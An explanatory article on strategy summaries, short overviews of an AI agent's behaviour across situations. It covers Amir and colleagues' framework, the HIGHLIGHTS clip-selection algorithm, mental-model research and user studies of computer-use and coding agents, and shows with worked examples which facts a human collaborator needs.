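# Strategy summaries for people who work with AI agents: what a collaborator needs to know beforehand

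## What a strategy summary is and why a collaborator might need one

A strategy summary is a short account of how an AI agent behaves across many situations, which a person watches or reads before working with the agent. It can take the form of video clips, pictures or text, and some researchers call it a policy summary. An agent is an AI system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal with some independence. The examples in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) include robot vacuums, self-driving cars and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who share a task with an agent have to plan around it, and they plan better if they know roughly what it will do.

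The idea comes from explainable AI, research that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users. Most of the work on summaries concerns reinforcement learning agents, which try actions, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behaviour to collect more of them. The agents most people now work with run on language models, but their users face much the same problem.

### An operator and an unfamiliar robot

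An operator about to send a search-and-rescue robot into a building after an earthquake may have years of experience and know the floor plan and where the victims probably are. But if she has never worked with this robot, she does not know what it will do at a cracked corridor, in thick smoke, or when two victims lie in opposite directions.

Reinforcement learning has terms for what she is missing. The robot's *state* is everything about its current situation that bears on what to do next, such as its position, its map, its battery level and the chance that the ceiling ahead will fall. Its *actions* are what it can do in each state, such as move forward, turn back or wait. A *reward* is a number that the designers attach to what happens, positive for finding a victim and negative for ending up under rubble. The *policy*, or strategy in everyday language, is the rule, written or learned, by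 which the agent picks an action in each state. Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the reward for each action in each state, and a function that gives the probability of each state that could follow.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for finding a victim, loses 1 point each minute, and loses 100 points if there is a collapse, which ends the mission. A victim lies at the far end of the cracked corridor, and the mission also ends when the robot gets there. Going round takes four minutes and is safe, so its Q-value is 10 − 4 = 6. Going through takes one minute and carries a 5% risk of collapse, so its Q-value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 3.5.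 A policy that picks the higher Q-value therefore goes round. The same policy goes through if the risk is below about 2.7%. At a 1% risk, for example, going through has a Q-value of 7.9.

The robot's behaviour doesn't reveal that threshold. An operator who has seen it avoid three cracked corridors could reasonably conclude that it always does, send a human rescuer through a fourth, and find the robot in the way.

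### Behaviour in advance, across situations

In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) argued that people should be able to learn such things beforehand, and that researchers should treat this as a problem in its own right. The paper, which appeared in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a conference on autonomous agents, proposes showing users what an agent does in a few carefully selected states so that they can form a general picture of its behavior. It also sets out a research agenda.

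Most explainable AI at the time instead produced local explanations, which describe why an agent took one particular action, usually after it had acted. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), the longer journal version, gives a medical example. A local explanation of a treatment policy might give the agent's reasons for prescribing a certain drug to a certain patient, while a summary would show patients in a range of conditions and the treatment the agent would assign to each.

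So the contrast involves both timing and scope, which can vary independently. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025), people complete a mission with an AI teammate in the video game Minecraft, then review the outcome and the agent's behaviour in a debriefing. The debriefing comes after the work, but it covers much more than one decision and is meant to help with later missions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert committee's review of the field, distinguishes a real-time display of what a system is doing from a backward-looking explanation of its reasoning. A strategy summary is neither of these. The committee leaves open which information people should get before, during or after the work.

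Amir and colleagues also distinguish a summary from two other ways of explaining an agent. One is to show the decision-making model itself, for instance as a decision tree, whereas a summary shows only the agent's behaviour in scenarios. The other is an interface through which users ask the agent what it would do in a given state. Such tools existed already, but they require users to think of the right questions, and an operator won't ask about a condition they have never considered, such as smoke.

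Local explanations are still useful alongside a summary, which can include a reason for each action it shows. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested this combination on agents for a highway-driving task and Pac-Man.

Amir and colleagues had three uses in mind for strategy summaries. A person may have to collaborate with an agent, as a surgeon does with a surgical robot. She may have to choose between interchangeable agents; their example is the voice assistants Siri, Cortana and Alexa. Or she may have to decide how much autonomy to give an agent, which requires some idea of what it will do with that autonomy. These uses call for different summaries. Someone choosing between two rescue robots needs to see only the situations in which they act differently. An operator who will work with one of them also needs to see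 the behaviour they share, because she has to fit her own actions around it. Of the three, the collaborator needs the most from a summary, because she has to know what the robot will do next and not just which robot is better overall.

### The three parts of the framework

Amir and colleagues divide strategy summarization into three parts: selecting states, representing them in terms people understand, and building an interface.

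They state the selection problem formally. Given a simulator of the agent, the designer chooses a set of pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_k, a_k), each containing a state and the action the agent takes in it. The designer can either fix the number k in advance or look for the smallest set that meets some guarantee, such as covering the full range of states. The selection should include the states likely to interest the user and be short enough to review easily. It should also suit the user's purpose and give some context, such as how often each situation arises. These requirements conflict, and there are several formulas for balancing them. For the rescue robot, a selection based only on how much is at stake could yield ten clips of the robot avoiding collapses and none of it encountering a fire.

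A summary needs its own representation of states because people usually can't read the agent's. The robot works from raw sensor inputs as well as a map. Amir and colleagues suggest that designers and rescue experts could together reduce all this to the current map and the likelihood of collapse in each area. That makes the clips understandable and leaves fewer distinct states to select from. But a reduced description can leave out something the policy depends on. If battery level affects the robot's route and the experts drop it, the operator will see the robot act differently in two situations that look identical, with no indication why.

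The interface determines how the material is presented to the user. Video suits a physical agent such as a robot or a car, while text or a static chart listing the actions may work better for an agent that gives investment advice. Amir and colleagues also wanted the user to be able to direct the summary. She might ask for one that concentrates on the riskiest states, or describe a rescue scenario and ask what the robot would do, in her own language and without changing system parameters. This partly restores the question-and-answer tools, but she now starts from a prepared overview.

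*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this framework, listing policy summaries as a separate category and describing the same three parts.

### Why people cannot simply work the policy out

A capable operator could do without a summary of a simple machine by studying its design or watching it for a while, but most agents have far too many states for that. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a building already give more than a million combinations, and looking at them all, at one per second, would take twelve days without sleep. Real agents have many more than twenty inputs, and most of them are not yes-or-no. Amir and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose state combines speed, weather, road conditions and distances with data from cameras, radar and laser sensors. Even a very experienced driver has probably never seen or thought about some of the situations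 it could face, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front.

Reading the design does not help much either, since people find it hard to predict a system's behaviour from its logic. They are also tempted to put themselves in the machine's place. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people can often infer how a human teammate is thinking from how they would think themselves, but that this usually fails with machines. The robot has different sensors and may respond to things that the operator cannot perceive.

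People's mental models of the systems they use are also limited. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which she uses to predict it. Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. Although they were reasonably experienced users, they pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. One woman wrote down partial results because she was afraid of accidentally erasing the calculator's memory.

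Norman concluded from this and similar observations that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, especially of a system they have not used for a while. They mix up similar devices and have trouble "running" a model in their heads to see what would happen. They also keep their models simple, and will put up with extra physical steps to save mental effort. The chapter gives no counts, so these are an expert's generalisations, not measurements. But if people's models of a pocket calculator are this patchy, their models of a robot with a learned policy will probably be no better. Amir and colleagues base this part of their argument on Norman.

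What a person remembers from a summary has the same weaknesses. The operator will simplify it, forget parts of it between missions, and confuse some of it with what she remembers about the last robot she used. Her memory of it can still be useful, because in Norman's account a mental model has to be functional, not technically accurate. She can forget the 2.7% threshold and still work well with the robot if she remembers that it will enter a cracked corridor when the risk looks low.

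### Ideas from human teamwork

The belief that a better mental model improves joint work comes mostly from research on human teams, which *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews. Team members share a mental model when they have similar ideas of their task and of each other's part in it. The psychologists who introduced the term thought that each member holds up to four models, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates and their tendencies, and how the team interacts. A strategy summary mainly adds to the model of teammates.

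The evidence from human teams is fairly good. In a field study of 71 military combat teams that Andrews and colleagues cite, teams performed better when their members had similar models of the task and of the teamwork. Similarity is not enough by itself, since a whole team can share a mistake. Other studies link accurate models to better results, though in some the effect was only marginal. Much of this evidence is correlational, and applying it to AI agents requires a further inference. Andrews and colleagues say that it remains unclear how shared models form in human-AI teams or how to measure them. In principle the agent also holds some model of the person, but a strategy summary informs only the person.

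Situation awareness is a related idea with a different time scale. It means knowing what is going on around you at the moment. Mica Endsley, who developed the concept for military aviation, divided it into three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, as when the operator sees that the robot has stopped at a doorway. The second is understanding what that means, in this case that the robot has detected a weak ceiling. The third is predicting what comes next, in this case that the robot will turn back and take the stairs. The National Academies report cites an analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance.

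A mental model is stored in long-term memory, while situation awareness arises on the spot, when a person applies the model to what she perceives. A briefing can give the operator the background knowledge she needs to expect the robot to turn round when she sees it stop. But it can't tell her that the robot has stopped at this doorway at this moment, so she also needs a live signal about the agent's current or next action.

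Engineers have turned these findings into requirements for the agent itself, usually summarized by saying that a good teammate is observable, predictable and directable. Klein and colleagues argued in 2004 that people doing closely linked work can plan their own actions only when they can accurately predict what the others will do. They cite airline pilots who were left wondering what the cockpit automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. An agent must also be directable, meaning that its partners can change its course as conditions change. A strategy summary mainly helps people predict what the agent will do. It helps them direct the agent only indirectly, because an operator who can see a bad move coming has time to prevent it.

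Klein and colleagues also describe how skilled human teams become predictable through long experience of working together. Organisations with high staff turnover lack that experience, and make up for it with explicit procedures and expectations set in advance. The operator and her new robot lack it too, and a strategy summary substitutes for it.

This arrangement is harder to maintain when agents keep changing. Klein and colleagues noted the irony that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable, and the problem has returned with agents that write software. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, describes a way for the agent to turn a user's preferences into reusable skills. One participant called such a skill "really necessary" because it replaced instructions that people had had to repeat. The study also identifies a tension between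 adapting to users and keeping the agent's behaviour clear to them. A summary describes an agent's policy at one point in time, so somebody has to update it as the agent changes.

### Better collaboration as a hypothesis

In their 2018 and 2019 papers, Amir and colleagues "hypothesize" that summaries will help users form mental models of agents, and that this will in turn support trust and collaboration. Both steps had some support at the time. In the group's own earlier experiments, people who watched summaries judged agents' capabilities better than people who watched baseline clips, and other researchers' work on robots suggested that more accurate mental models can improve joint performance. But nobody had yet tested whether summaries improve teamwork by giving people a summary, having them work with the agent and measuring the result. The 2019 paper includes such a test among the evaluations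 it recommends.

In a review of research on human-AI teams, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report that these teams frequently underperform, and they attribute this to poor team cognition and inadequate mutual understanding. Strategy summaries are meant to improve that understanding, but many studies test only whether they do so, not whether people then work better with the agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants saw two kinds of summary of a team of agents. They answered questions about the agents' coordination better with the new kind than with the baseline. The study measured their answers and ratings but did not have them work with the agents.

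In studies of joint work, the second link looks weaker than the hypothesis suggests. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people fly simulated reconnaissance missions with an AI-controlled aircraft. A written briefing or a practice round beforehand changed the strategies people used but left average scores about the same.

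## Working out what the collaborator must know

A briefing has room for only a few facts about an agent, and many true facts make no difference to how the work goes. A good way to choose is to list the decisions the collaborator will have to make, then include the facts that would lead her to decide differently and better. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, describes a good mental model as one that helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system, and understand its limits. This description is less useful for choosing, because almost any fact about an agent could help a user do one of these things.

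### Six decisions and the facts that settle them

Most joint work with an agent involves six kinds of decision. The rescue robot's operator has to divide the work between herself and the robot, time her actions, keep out of its way, hand tasks over to it, check its results and step in when something goes wrong. Each decision depends on different facts about the robot.

| Decision | Facts that settle it | What the operator might learn |
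|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | The agent's goals and priorities, and what it does better or worse than the person | It looks for the victims it can reach safely and leaves the others. |
| Timing her own actions | Its usual order of work, and how long each step takes | It maps a whole floor before it approaches anyone. |
| Keeping out of the way | What makes it change course, and how it reacts to a person nearby | It turns round in thick smoke, and it waits for people ahead of it to move. |
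| Handing over | What it needs at the start, what it assumes if nobody tells it, and how it hands a job back | Without a floor plan, it starts at the nearest door. |
| Checking results | The kinds of case it gets wrong, and whether it checks its own work | It often misses people who are lying under furniture. |
| Stepping in | When it asks, when it stops, and how it behaves when it is stuck | It asks before entering a burning room, but if it loses its map it stands still and sends no message. |

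An agent's goals and priorities are the most useful things to know, because a person can work out other facts from them. An operator who knows that the robot's penalty for a collapse is ten times its reward for finding a victim can guess how it will treat a cracked staircase, even if no clip showed her one. But this takes effort, and Norman's calculator users went out of their way to avoid mental effort. For a decision that comes up often or leaves little time to think, she needs to be told directly what the robot will do.

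### An example with two routes

Suppose a medic and a robot both carry supplies from a depot to a field hospital. They can take a north or a south corridor, each too narrow for them to pass each other. A round takes 6 minutes if they take different corridors and 10 minutes if they meet. The robot goes north in 70% of rounds, and the medic has to choose before she sees which way it turns.

If she chooses at random, they meet half the time and a round averages 8 minutes. After a while she will notice that the robot usually goes north and start going south every time. They then meet in 30% of rounds, and the average falls to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 minutes.

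To do better, she has to know what makes the robot go south. Suppose it goes south when its load is heavy, because the north corridor has a ramp, and north when its load is light. She can see the load at the depot, so she takes the other corridor each time. They never meet, and every round takes 6 minutes.

This one fact saves 1.2 minutes a round. If the summary that contains it takes 12 minutes to read, a medic makes up the reading time after 10 rounds. A medic who will do only five rounds is better off without it. So is one who would have spotted the pattern herself after eight rounds, since by then the summary would have saved her only 9.6 minutes.

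Real summaries are not perfectly accurate. Let q be the probability that the medic, using the summary, predicts the robot's route correctly, and suppose that she always takes the corridor she expects the robot not to take. A round then averages 6q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 4q minutes. If q is 90%, the average is 6.4 minutes, and she recovers the reading time after 15 rounds. If q is 70%, the average is 7.2 minutes, the same as with no summary, and below 70% she does worse. Her new plan differs from "always go south" only when she expects the robot to go south, so it helps only if she is right in more than half of those rounds.

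A summary that lets her predict the route 65% of the time would therefore slow the team down to 7.4 minutes a round. It could still look like a success on a questionnaire, because guessing between two routes would score 50%. A fair test would compare the summary with the habit she would have formed without it.

The same arithmetic applies to rare events. If the robot gets stuck once in a hundred rounds and blocks both corridors for two hours, the average delay is 1.2 minutes a round. A fact that lets her prevent this is worth as much as knowing about the heavy loads, though she may work for weeks before she needs it.

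### When knowing more is worth nothing

The value of a fact is the average result when the person chooses after learning it, minus the average result when she chooses without it. If the same choice is best either way, the fact has no value for that decision.

Suppose the north corridor takes the medic five minutes longer than the south one. Going south takes her at most 10 minutes, even if she meets the robot, while going north takes at least 11. She should go south in every round, so she no longer needs to know what makes the robot go south. Similarly, if only the robot can enter a smoke-filled room and only the medic can treat a burn, the division of labour is obvious and the robot's priorities won't change it, though they may still affect when she should be at the door.

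Telling her a fact is also useless if she will find it out before she needs it. If the robot always leaves the depot first, she can watch which way it turns. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) similarly notes that when an agent carries out a long plan, describing in detail the steps a user already expects may be redundant.

She may also be unable to use the fact. If the robot chose its route by the temperature of its motor, and she had no way to tell that temperature from the outside, knowing the rule wouldn't help her. She would still go south and meet the robot 30% of the time. If the robot instead always waited to see which corridor she took and then chose the other, she would need to know only that, and its preference for the north wouldn't matter.

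These calculations require knowing what the decisions are and what people would do without help. Both are easy to list for the medic, but researchers have had to watch and question people who work with language-model agents to find them out.

### Handing work over and getting it back

New users of these agents often have trouble with the first step, giving the agent its job. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people using Operator and Manus, two commercial agents that can operate a computer. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. In a one-hour video session, each participant did two tasks while thinking aloud, with 20 minutes per task, and then answered questions. The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

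Most participants got reasonable results, but they did not know how much to put in the first instruction. Some gave only the first step, planning to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others tried to write a perfect instruction because they were afraid of setting off a lot of unwanted work, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". One participant expected to have to supply source material for the slides and found that the agent did the research itself. None of them knew what the agent would treat as its task or what it would fill in without being told.

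Handing control back to the user also caused confusion. When Operator needed someone to sign in to Google Slides, it asked the user to press a button labelled "Take Over", sign in, and return control. Some people thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and one complained that "you're throwing the job back at me". A sentence beforehand explaining what the request meant and what would happen afterwards would probably have prevented this.

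Experienced users deal with the uncertainty by writing more. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers at their own institution to plan a project lasting several months. All had a lot of experience with long-running AI tools. Each wrote one project document for a human colleague and one for an AI system, and had 20 minutes to write each. The documents for people averaged 175 words, and those for the AI averaged 346. All 16 participants told the AI in detail what form its output should take, and half listed the sources it should use.

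Their reasons show how they expected an agent to handle gaps in its instructions. One engineer thought that an AI told only to "use a database" might pick a powerful system that would be very hard to maintain, while a colleague would see that the project needed something simpler. Nobody ran the documents through an AI model, so the study is evidence of what these people believed about the AI models of 2025, not of how the models would have behaved. If that belief is out of date, they are writing instructions the agent doesn't need. With a summary of how the agent handles such gaps, they could see which instructions to leave out.

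Software developers often store such instructions in a file that the coding agent receives with each request. In *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), Dong, Sampath and colleagues examined 91 of these files, each from a different project at one large technology company. They derived 15 categories of desired behaviour from 15 of the files, then used a language model to sort the rules in the rest into those categories. In a check on five files, 94% of the labels the model assigned were correct, and it assigned 91% of the labels it should have.

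Many of the rules concern the code itself, but others describe how the agent and the developer share the work. Under one rule, the agent writes a placeholder into the code, then asks the developer to run a command that replaces it with a real identifier. A developer who had not read the rule might think the job was finished once the agent had written the placeholder.

These files are an easy source of facts for a summary, but a rule only records what somebody wants the agent to do, and the agent may not always do it. Someone has to watch the agent work with the rules in force to be able to tell a new team member how it behaves.

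### Knowing when the agent will ask, stop or get stuck

In the study by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 people ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze and gave no error message. Many users did not notice the problem, and others blamed their own computer or themselves. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing." Another said they could have made up for the agent's failure by taking more initiative in troubleshooting.

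Before stepping in, these users needed to know what a stuck agent looks like and what would happen if they intervened. Manus invites people to send further messages while it works, but some held back because they thought a new message might derail it or lose its progress. Others asked for a pause or stop button.

The experienced users in the study by Petridis and colleagues worried that the agent would not stop. One assumed that it would "just steamroll right ahead", and about half wrote conditions under which it had to pause and report. One document required a daily update and immediate contact if the AI was uncertain. Some participants also wanted the pauses to slow the agent down so they could keep up. The order and pace of the work mattered to them as much as its quality, because they had to fit their own reading and decisions around it.

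Rules for coding agents can differ a lot on when the agent should ask a question. Dong and colleagues quote one that tells the agent to offer two to four suggested answers whenever it asks a question, but not to ask if it can find the answer with its tools. Another tells it to work out what a test should do from the test's name if the developer has written no description. Developers on both projects need examples of what the agent asks about and what it settles alone, because they couldn't work that out from a summary that only says "it asks when it is unsure".

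*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* argues that an agent should get permission before actions that use up resources, cannot be reversed or might go against the user's preferences. If an agent does not reliably ask, the cases where it acts without permission are among the most valuable facts in a summary, because once the person sees the action it is too late to prevent it.

A collaborator needs to know more when several agents work together. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people at Microsoft who were developing such systems. The interviewees thought of the agents as a team with different roles, such as assistant and reviewer. They worried about errors passing from one agent to the next and about agents getting caught in unproductive loops. Someone supervising such a team has to know what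 each agent does, which other agents a mistake will affect and what ends a loop.

### Checking results and dividing the work

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know at the outset about the system's known strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tends to grade cancers as more or less severe. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

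The system only gives advice, so the study doesn't help with questions of timing or keeping out of the AI's way. But it is directly relevant to deciding which results to check and which cases to leave to the AI.

Members of the same group wrote training materials based on these requests and found that answering them was not enough. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that pathologists could not use standard accuracy figures to decide how to work with the AI. One reason was that they did not know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case, so they could not compare it with the AI's to judge who should decide.

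The team therefore compared the AI with general pathologists. It found that the AI was particularly good at separating the two lowest grades of cancer, and could keep pathologists from grading a grade 1 cancer as grade 2. The training materials advised pathologists who hesitate between the two grades to consider the AI's answer carefully if it has chosen grade 1.

Twenty pathologists then used the assistant in an eight-week slide-review study and received a short reminder of the materials each week. Seventeen completed a survey at the end, and many named this advice as the most valuable part. The nine who mentioned it graded 78% of cases correctly with the AI's help, compared with 72% for the eight who did not. Without the AI, the two groups scored 71% and 69%.

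The comparison measures results, not just opinion, but the researchers made it afterwards and did not assign anyone to remember the advice. People who remember instructions may also use the AI more carefully in other ways. The similar scores without the AI suggest that the nine were not simply better pathologists, though with 17 people that is hard to rule out.

People interviewed more recently asked for similar information. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, spoke to eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They wanted to know which patients a model had learned from, how well it performs in terms that matter for treatment, and exactly when not to use it. In one case that Mingels cites, a tool designed to estimate the risk of breast cancer returning after treatment gave inadequate recommendations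 when people used it to guide the first treatment.

### What people ask for and what they need

What people ask to know and what they need for their decisions overlap most on the agent's limits. Pathologists and other clinicians ask about these limits, and nobody can sensibly divide or check the work without knowing them. Requests for background, such as the training data, are harder to judge. Background is useful if the person can act on it, as a doctor can when she compares her patient with the patients in the data, but the robot's training history would not change what the medic in the corridor does.

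Cai and colleagues got information that doctors could use in decisions by changing how they asked engineers about a model's inputs. When asked to describe the inputs, one engineer answered "images and metadata". The researchers then asked which inputs a doctor would normally consider but the model does not take in, and learned that the model had no information about how the disease had developed over time. A doctor who knows this can tell when to rely on her own knowledge of the patient.

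People do not always ask for what they need to know. Those who misread the "Take Over" button did not know they had misunderstood it, and those who waited for a frozen agent did not know they needed to recognise one. Users also leave out what they take for granted, as when the developers who wrote rules for coding agents often did not mention that the code should work. Researchers find such gaps by watching people, and would miss many of them in an interview.

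People also ask for information they then ignore. *Building Appropriate Mental Models* studied an agentic chatbot that searches for information, with 24 participants from a large technology company. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a blog post about the study, 16 wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details on offer. Many judged answers by simple signs such as length instead of the credibility of the sources, and they were often confident in wrong answers. Because these users had to decide whether to trust an answer, a short warning that long answers are not more reliable might have helped them more than a full account of the logic, though the post reports no test of this.

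Satisfaction is also a poor guide. In the study by Shome and colleagues, average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task, in the same sessions that produced the misunderstandings. Some participants asked for regular progress reports, and others wanted only the final result. The collaborator's decisions are a better guide here too. Someone who can still stop a wrong booking can use progress reports, while someone who will only read a finished draft may not need them.

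None of these studies had people share a physical space with an agent. The case that people need particular facts to keep out of an agent's way still rests mostly on reasoning like the two-route example and on what people need from human teammates.

When people expect the wrong thing, changing the agent can also help. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that users held conflicting mental models of a dialogue system that provides information, and that the validity of these models affected how well their conversations went. Adapting the system's behaviour to users' expectations made the conversations more efficient and more successful. If nearly every new user gets the same fact about an agent wrong, changing the agent may be easier than explaining the fact.

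### A checklist for preparing a summary

The answers to these questions are rarely all in one place. Cai and colleagues found that different engineers knew about different oddities of their model, so the researchers had to gather this knowledge from each of them. For agents built on language models, developers' published documents can help, and so can watching a new user for an hour.

1. Which decisions will this person make while working with the agent? Go through dividing the work, timing, keeping out of the way, handing over, checking and stepping in, and write down the actual moments when each comes up.
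2. What would she do at those moments without a briefing, after a few rounds of experience? The summary has to beat that.
3. What is the agent trying to achieve, and what does it sacrifice when two goals conflict?
4. In what order does it usually work, and how long do the steps take?
5. What makes it depart from that order, and can she see the cause in time to act?
6. What does it do if she gets in its way, sends a message halfway through or changes something it is working on?
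7. What does she have to supply at the start, and what will the agent assume if she leaves it out?
8. When it hands work back, what exactly does it want from her, and what will it do next?
9. On which kinds of case is it worse than she is, and on which is it better? What would she normally take into account that it cannot see?
10. What does it ask about, and which costly or irreversible actions does it take without asking?
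11. How does it look when it is stuck, and what is the safe way to stop it?
12. For each answer, what would she do differently, how often would that happen, and how much would it save? Cut the answer if she would do the same anyway, if she could not use it, or if the agent will show her in time.

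## Choosing which situations to show

Once designers know what the collaborator has to learn, they must find situations that show it. A simulator can supply unlimited runs of the agent, but the operator of a rescue robot will watch only a few minutes of them. The selection problem is to pick the k moments from all the runs that will teach the operator the most.

Most methods pick short clips because a single state and action are hard to interpret without what came before and after. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) point out that a viewer learns very little from watching a self-driving car for one second. Each of their clips shows consecutive states and the action the agent took in each. They used five clips of 40 states, so viewers saw 200 states selected from 50 simulated games.

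The easiest way to fill those 200 places is to show the start of a run until time is up. Another simple way is to pick clips at random, but these mostly show whatever the agent spends most of its time doing, such as sitting in traffic. Researchers use both as baselines, and a selection method has to beat them to be worth using.

### Four reasons to show a situation

Amir and colleagues suggest choosing situations by their importance, their coverage of the state space, their likelihood, or the disagreement between agents.

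A situation is important if a lot depends on what the agent does in it. Selecting by importance finds the moments when the robot could bring down a ceiling. It misses routine behaviour that a partner needs to know about to time her own work, such as the order in which the robot searches rooms. It can also select many similar moments.

Selecting for coverage corrects the repetition by spreading the clips over different kinds of situation. For the rescue robot, these might include poor visibility, a fire, and victims scattered over several places. The designer needs a measure of how similar two states are, and Amir and colleagues propose letting users or experts in the field adjust it. Coverage alone doesn't account for consequences, so the summary can include clips of unusual situations in which every action turns out equally well.

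Selecting situations by likelihood shows how the agent typically behaves but usually misses rare problems. If a robot gets stuck in one round out of a hundred, five randomly chosen rounds have only about a 5% chance of including one where it gets stuck. Likelihood can also be given in a caption for each situation, which Amir and Amir recommend so that viewers don't give one striking event too much or too little weight.

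Disagreement picks out situations in which two agents would act differently, so it misses the shared behaviour that a collaborator also has to know.

These criteria work better in combination. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) made video summaries from several kinds of noteworthy moment in an agent's history, and found that this variety was crucial for people to understand what the agents did well and badly. Other researchers choose the examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the whole policy. The best choice depends on how people generalise from examples.

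### How HIGHLIGHTS selects clips

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that gives Amir and Amir's paper its name, selects by importance. It measures the importance of a state s by the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

Suppose the rescue robot stands at the edge of a collapsed floor. Turning back has a Q-value of 40, waiting has 38, and going forward has −60, so the importance is 40 − (−60) = 100. In an open corridor, where its three actions have Q-values of 40, 39 and 38, the importance is 2. A mistake would do far more harm at the edge than in the corridor.

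With the settings from the experiments, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the agent in simulation and keep a rolling record of the last 40 states and actions.
2. Calculate the importance of each new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add the state. If it is full, find the least important state in it, and replace that one if the new state is more important.
4. After adding a state, let the run continue for ten more states and then save the rolling record as the clip. The viewer will see what led up to the moment and what followed.
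5. Consider no further states until 50 have passed, so that clips do not overlap.
6. Stop after 50 games.

The algorithm goes through the runs only once, so it needs little memory and can work while the agent is still training. The single pass also means that step 5 can skip a very important state just because it comes soon after a less important one, but a similar state will often turn up again over 50 games.

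A bigger problem is that the five most important states may all show nearly the same narrow escape. Amir and Amir therefore made a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which changes step 3 so that a new state can replace only the state in the summary that is most similar to it. A less important state can then stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important.

Both versions rely on the agent's own Q-values. A badly trained agent may give similar values to a safe move and a disastrous one, so the algorithm will skip a situation that any person would want to see. Amir and Amir also warn that the lowest Q-value means little when there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst of them.

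### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, a game where the player eats pellets in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the score, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

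The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. Random clips were often enough to tell the weakest agent from the strongest because the two differed so much, while the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary.

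Clips from the start of a game worked particularly badly for comparing the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to compare. Viewers often described the strongest agent's play as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game. Anyone who gets to know an agent by watching its first few minutes of play could be misled in the same way.

A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were about three times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS only when viewers compared the two weaker agents, where it raised the odds about fourfold. Many viewers said they based that choice on a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent, or on one in which the other agent ate ghosts. One well-chosen clip can evidently be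 enough for viewers to choose correctly between similar agents, so an unrepresentative clip could mislead them.

The viewers' impressions poorly reflected how much they had learned. In the first experiment, they did better with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but they were no more confident. They rated HIGHLIGHTS summaries as clearly more helpful only for the strongest agent, which had more skills to show.

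Later studies support the method for Pac-Man. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 people summaries of neural-network agents, selected either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or by likelihood. When no further explanation was added, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were better at choosing the stronger agent. They were also better at identifying the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, which is closer to what a collaborator needs. But in a highway-driving task, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* found no significant advantage for HIGHLIGHTS over frequent states. The paper suggests this is because the highway allows so little variety of behaviour that almost any selection shows most of it.

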